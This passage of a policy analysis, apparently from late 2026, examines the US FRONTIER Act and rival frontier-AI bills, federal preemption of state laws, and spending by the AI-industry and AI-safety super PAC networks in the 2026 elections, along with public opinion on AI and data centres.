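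The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the ordinary meaning. The definition covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this requires the chance, not the disaster, to be present now, so the Secretary could act against a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year. A developer would surely ask a judge to read "imminent" more narrowly.

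The bill would also protect developers by making an order under these rules the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock had criticised officials for using legally doubtful powers that were not designed for AI and gave companies no due process. The FRONTIER Act would instead require written reasons, deadlines and a hearing. But an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign customers.

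### What states would lose

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", a summary of the bill on Trahan's website lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general who opted in to receive the federal reports could sue developers for the federal penalties.

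This bar is much narrower than the one in the June draft, and the change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light-touch transparency rules. The group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the bar, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wanted further improvements.

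The July text goes further than the June draft in one respect, because its bar on state laws has no end date. The June bar would have expired after three years. The new bar would also apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans. For much of that year, a developer might not have to publish a plan under either state or federal law. Congress could easily close this gap by delaying the bar until the federal duties begin.

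States could probably still pass a stricter kind of rule, SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that Congress meant to block such bans too, citing another passage that preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they put no duties on developers over training or release.

### Trahan's revisions

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed revisions that address several of these problems. The bill would become a federal minimum, so states could keep their laws and add stricter ones. Developers would be assigned an evaluator, so they could not pick a lenient one. Officials could issue corrective orders, so the company in the March example could no longer ignore the evaluator's criticism.

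Trahan also wants a new office in the Commerce Department. The July text would create an under secretary with a great deal to do in 180 days, but it authorises no money beyond the fees that cover registration. The office would help only if Congress also paid for enough technical staff.

The floor will probably be the hardest of these changes to pass. Some conservatives accepted the bill's duties in return for a single set of rules, and a floor would let states add stricter ones. Assigned evaluators and corrective orders would strengthen federal oversight without changing state law, so Congress could adopt them even if it kept the ceiling.

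### The rival proposals

The table compares the two versions of the FRONTIER Act with three other proposals. A dash means that the answer is not established.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revisions | Senate talks | Hawley–Blumenthal | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published bill | Proposed changes | Reported from unnamed sources | Published bill | Leaked draft |
| Who sets the standard? | Commerce Department sets minimums for safety plans | Commerce Department, with a new office | Congress, through a duty of care | Energy Department | Congress, for blocking a model |
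| Who tests? | Licensed evaluators that developers choose | Assigned evaluators | — | Energy Department | — |
| Can government stop a release? | Yes, by order; courts review final orders | Yes; corrective orders added | Yes; the company can then go to court | Yes, if the developer is not taking part in testing | Only if a court agrees |
| Who is liable? | Developers, for fines; no new right for victims | — | Developers that breach the duty | Developers, for at least $1 million a day | — |
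| What happens to state law? | Ceiling on three subjects | Floor | — | — | Overrides SB 53 |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks. In September, Reuters' sources described a duty of care. It would be broader than the FRONTIER Act's duties, because a developer could breach it even while following its safety plan, and less predictable. The power to block models that the sources described was closer to the House bill's, with the government acting first and the company going to court afterwards.

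Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own framework, under which the government would do more of the testing itself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that she wants the national laboratories and federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to take the lead. Officials can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons that a private evaluator may not have. But they may also answer to a president who wants a particular model released or held back, which is a reason to keep some private evaluators too. Americans for Responsible Innovation leans towards Cantwell's approach, and its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* includes government-led checks among the group's conditions for a federal law.

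Londoño of the Cato Institute liked parts of Cantwell's framework but insisted that federal law must override state laws. He argued that experience with other digital technologies had shown a patchwork of state rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". His criticism applies less to the three state frontier-model laws because they barely conflict.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also have the Energy Department do the testing. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, describes this as submitting models "for potential nationalization" before developers get permission to sell them. That description is hostile, because testing a model does not transfer its ownership. But a developer could not release a model without taking part, so libertarians are right to treat the programme as close to a licence.

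Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would certainly give officials less power to block a model, because they would first have to persuade a judge. The model could stay in use while the judge decided, whereas an order under the House bill would take effect as soon as the company received it.

Anthropic has an answer to part of this criticism, because a judge would make it harder for the administration to hold back models without specifying its criteria. The administration did this regularly in 2026, as ARI itself complained. Congress could meet both concerns by letting the government impose a short emergency order that a judge must confirm within days. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act does this.

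On the day of Trahan's revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can attract supporters before anyone has to settle the details. The FRONTIER Act shows how much is left to settle, because the reach of its strongest powers depends on single words such as "imminent" and "new".

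### The voluntary accord

The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached on September 29, 2026, promises internal controls and outside audits. The audits resemble the yearly ones in the FRONTIER Act, but the accord is not legally binding. Under the bill, a company that skipped the audit could owe $1 million a day, and the public would see at least a redacted report.

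Existing law might make the promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised its audits and then secretly stopped them could face a lawsuit. The case would be much weaker against a company that announced it was leaving the accord or carried out a superficial audit exactly as promised.

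Trump also signed an executive order that day. An order can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, but it can't create a new fine for companies that break a voluntary promise, and the next president could revoke it. The accord could still be useful if it gives auditors and companies practice before a law requires audits, but it may also lead some members of Congress to think no law is needed.

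### Stalled until January

The House did not act quickly on these bills. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees on July 23, with no further action by September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

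The number of proposals was an obstacle. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and each one gave its supporters a reason to hold out for something better.

Opponents blocked two AI safety bills in the Senate in September. Senate rules make this easy because a single objection can stop a bill brought up by unanimous consent, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 votes. Sponsors of a safety bill therefore need both public support and the backing of party leaders, who control the Senate's schedule.

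Members will have to reintroduce their bills after the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek that there seemed to be support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports. Every version of the FRONTIER Act includes such tests and reports, so they are the parts most likely to survive.

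Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. That gives Republicans considerable power over the clause on state laws. Trahan's floor appeals to the safety groups, but Obernolte wanted a ceiling. A compromise could keep the July bill's narrow ceiling, but delay it until the federal duties begin and let it expire after a few years. The states would lose less than under the July bill, and developers would still get a single set of rules on the subjects it covers.

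## Who pays for each side, and what has the money bought?

In Congress, which will settle the question of state law in 2027, company lobbyists far outnumber those from safety groups. Election spending is less lopsided, and in 2026 the committees that favour stricter AI rules outspent their light-touch rivals. It is hard to find a general-election race that either side's money decided, because the Democrats' very good year is a simpler explanation for most of the close results.

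### Counting the lobbyists

Federal lobbyists file public forms that describe what they worked on and for whom. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted the lobbyists whose forms mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once. It found 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The paper was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules.

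The search counted a lobbyist who spent most of the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI on one form the same as one who worked only on frontier models. It also missed some relevant work, because a form that lists only "energy infrastructure" may be about data centres. The total is good evidence that AI has become a routine concern for American business, but it doesn't show how many people lobby about safety rules.

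Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, and Andreessen Horowitz had 42. Unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, including safety groups, accounted for the other 1,094 pairings, or 18%. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, had two lobbyists at the end.

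Companies lobby for different things. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists, more than Google, but has little reason to care about compute thresholds. A lobbyist for Anthropic counts as a corporate lobbyist even when asking for audits.

Public Citizen's researchers write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their count alone can't show that. In 2025, when there were more AI lobbyists than ever, the industry's allies twice failed to get Congress to block state laws. But being outnumbered is a bigger handicap for safety groups, because they have to get a bill through committees, both chambers and the president, while a company that wants no federal rules gets its way whenever Congress does nothing.

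### Two networks with arms in both parties

Most of the election money has come through two networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
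| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future depends on very few donors. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found federal filings showing $125 million in contributions from OpenAI's president, his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity.

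Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, runs ads about policy rather than candidates. It argues for federal instead of state regulation and planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, co-founded the nonprofit Public First Action. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

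The networks' policies are closer than their attacks on each other suggest. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and supports New York's RAISE Act in the weaker form that the governor signed. Carson has fought preemption, but he also told CNBC that it would be natural for Congress to pass a comprehensive law.

Voters learn little of this from the advertisements. Leading the Future paid for one in Utah that praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Such an advertisement can still serve its sponsors, because the winner knows who helped and other politicians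 see what might happen if they become the next target.

### What each network hides

Leading the Future names its donors but obscures which suppliers it pays. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that by late October American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, both Delaware companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the two companies were formed on the same day and list mail centres as their official addresses.

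Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the group alleges that the companies are shells that hide how the super PACs spend their money, which violates federal reporting rules. It suggests that the real suppliers may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The charge is plausible, but it remains unproven because the commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

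Public First Action, a nonprofit, had given its three super PACs $24.3 million by late October, and the filings for that money list only the nonprofit, not its donors. Anthropic chose to announce its gifts. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given, but most of the other donors remain anonymous. This secrecy is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more open, although Build American AI also keeps its donors private.

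Anthropic's gifts came with the condition that Public First Action could not spend them on elections, but they could still free up other donors' money for that purpose. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend that gift on education and the full $40 million on elections without breaking the condition. Nobody outside Public First Action can tell whether it did anything similar.

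### The charges about motives

Leading the Future's main donors own large stakes in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules, so the charge of self-interest is fair. That self-interest helps explain why they spend so much, but whether a single national framework is a good idea depends on what it contains.

Critics say much the same of Anthropic. Tech Influence Watch, a spending tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, alleges that campaigns in the name of safety often serve to disadvantage competitors. However, the state laws that Public First defends bind Anthropic as tightly as its closest rival, OpenAI, whose president pays for the other network, so they would be a poor way of hurting OpenAI. Anthropic's motives are probably still mixed, because smaller challengers would have more to fear from the laws, and Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers think of it as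 the responsible AI company.

Rich donors fund both sides. On the safety side, Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, finances You Can Push Back, a super PAC that concentrates on AI regulation. Leading the Future relies at least as heavily on a few very rich donors. Gage lists OpenAI staff among the donors to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First, so people from OpenAI have paid for both sides. Critics also charge that a few billionaires have paid for the alarm about AI, but money can't explain why so many AI researchers told AI Impacts in 2023, two years before either network existed, that they saw some risk of extinction.

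The charge of foreign influence comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that wants America to build AI faster. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) points to Chinese state media, nonprofits funded by an American businessman in Shanghai, and European billionaires. Most of the paper's evidence is about opponents of data centres. It cites an estimate that twelve such groups had received more than $39 million from foreign donors.

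Some of the links the institute draws are weak. A foundation set up by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave about $1.3 million in 2024 to the charity arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which signed a letter for a data centre moratorium in December 2025. The group works mainly on banking, so the grant may have had nothing to do with AI. The institute also treats the 107 days between that letter and the Sanders moratorium bill as a sign of coordination, but letters to Congress are usually meant to prompt action, so the timing is weak evidence. It traces no foreign money to Public First. Foreign nationals may not fund American election campaigns, but outsiders can't check whether nonprofits on either side comply if they keep their donors private.

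### How Alex Bores lost

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee nearly always wins. Leading the Future soon set out to defeat him. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The network objected to him largely because he had wanted a stricter act than the one it later supported.

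*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The safety side, including its allies, spent $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). All outside groups spent more than $40 million, so at least $13 million came from groups that were not part of the AI fight. Bores lost in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

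Bores lost even though his AI allies outspent his AI opponents by more than two to one, so money did not decide the race. It is harder to say whether the attacks worked, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted AI rules had another candidate to choose. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

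Leading the Future spent $8.1 million and got another Democrat who supports AI safety. It may have cared more about frightening other legislators, but there is little sign that they were frightened. Within about five weeks of the primary, the governor of Illinois had signed the country's strictest frontier-model law and six House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act. Some politicians may have dropped bills without outsiders ever knowing.

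In an article that Encode reposted, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", arguing that pressure from his super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. As head of the losing campaign, Carson had a strong motive to claim success, and OpenAI had other reasons to worry about its reputation. But the $15 million showed legislators that a supporter of AI rules could expect help if the industry attacked.

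### Why the totals differ

AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections by one count and $79 million by another. The lower figure is from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker covers federal filings from a chosen set of committees with known ties to the AI industry. Gage reports that, as of November 6, the tracker showed $27.9 million in spending by light-touch groups and $44.4 million by safety and populist groups.

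The higher figure is from Tech Influence Watch and covers 68 House and Senate seats. Its list of committees evidently differs from the one Transformer's tracker uses. In the South Carolina Senate race, Transformer shows $3.2 million in support of the Republican, Darline Graham, while Tech Influence Watch shows $4.8 million, including money from a super PAC that promotes data centres. This race accounts for nearly a quarter of the $6.7 million gap. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $250 million, which includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending.

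All these totals understate what the two sides spent on politics, because they leave out Build American AI's issue advertising and the money AI super PACs put into state races, which *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes. Much of the safety side's lead also comes from one primary. Without the Bores race, its total would fall from $44.4 million to roughly $25 million, and the other side's from $27.9 million to roughly $20 million.

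### The results in November

Both networks did much less in the general election than in the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed filings up to late October and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That may be why the networks pulled back, but they have not confirmed it, and Leading the Future may have wanted to save money for 2028. It finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

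The table shows how the best-known candidates of each network did. Most were in competitive races.

| | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

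All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had supported them. This suggests that voters were not choosing between strict and light-touch AI policy. In Florida, where Moskowitz and Singer ran against each other, Public First's Republican committee spent about $857,000 on Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost by five points.

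One of these winners, Wiener, matters a great deal for policy because he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and will enter the House in January. But his San Francisco seat was safe for a Democrat, so Public First can't take much credit for his November victory.

The populist committees have the most impressive record. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which teachers' unions help to fund, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

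### Why win rates mislead

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only the Bores race. These results don't prove influence, because a super PAC can choose to back candidates who would win anyway. In Texas, American Mission spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on a candidate named Steinmann. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that neither race was close, since both candidates won more than half the vote in their primaries and avoided a run-off.

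Suppose a super PAC's advertisements change no votes. It backs 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 78 wins from the first group and 10 from the second, so it can claim a success rate of 88%.

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, has a similar record. A newsletter credited it with backing the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which is little better than chance.

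Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can still be useful. It buys goodwill from someone who will vote on AI bills, and a high success rate may persuade other lawmakers that the network is dangerous to oppose. But that influence depends on lawmakers believing the network can sway voters, and a few expensive defeats can destroy that belief.

### Can advertising change votes?

Political scientists have found that advertising usually has small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most of the experiments tested door-to-door visits, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on presidential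 campaign advertisements and found that watching one ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point on average.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared places where one side had advertised more than the other between 2000 and 2018. They found that television advertising won votes, and that its effect was much larger in less prominent contests than in presidential ones, probably because voters start out knowing less about the candidates.

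In South Carolina, Graham lost by 4.4 points, so the advertisements would have had to move another 2.2% of voters from her opponent to her, which is a lot for a Senate race with well-known party labels. The money may even have hurt her, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support an issue. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll. Most voters also never learn who funds an advertisement, so the poll result exaggerates the likely effect.

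Primaries are a better place to spend because all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters have no strong preference. Both networks evidently thought so, as they spent $50.7 million on primaries. But money helps a candidate most when the other side has little, and in New York both networks spent heavily, so much of the advertising probably cancelled out.

A single election result is weak evidence of what political spending achieves, as Senator Sherrod Brown's two campaigns in Ohio show. He lost in 2024 after the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against him, and Fairshake claimed the credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of office, but the national mood had changed more than the advertising, and he won.

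Despite their spending, neither AI network had secured the federal law it wanted by early December 2026. Their model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024, before Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of digital money. But the cryptocurrency industry had a sympathetic president and faced less organised opposition than the AI industry does. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

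### What voters want

Public opinion now worries the industry more than any super PAC does. In a CNN poll of September 2026, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). But people can be concerned about jobs, children, electricity bills or extinction, and each concern leads to a different law.

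The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, is just as unclear. This kind of question doesn't make people choose between issues, so the same voter could also call prices, health care and immigration major factors. It also doesn't show which way AI moved them. Somebody who voted to protect jobs at a planned data centre could have given the same answer as somebody who voted to block the project.

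In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. This suggests that public support for regulation does not disappear when it means slower development. But the question combined safety with data security, and it did not mention audits, licences or state law, the issues Congress has to decide.

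The evidence on data centres is stronger because people have voted on them. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already high, so the results overstate national opposition, but polls also show opposition. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, according to a Washington Post poll that Bitcoin Policy Institute cites.

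Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, but in 2026 they used the theme in 136 federal and governors' races, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to conclude that this message won the election. Its report shows that little of the message was about frontier models. The most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. New members who won with this message have made promises about electricity bills, but not about safety plans or audits.

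Members of Congress also treat data centres and frontier-model rules differently. Newsweek scored their positions on AI from one, for a sceptic, to five, for a booster. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while Rouhandeh describes the overall results as largely mixed across party lines. Frontier-model rules can therefore attract Republicans who would not vote against a data centre, such as the FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors, and Democrats who reject a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the Sanders data centre bill "China First", but also said Congress could put "appropriate guardrails" on AI.
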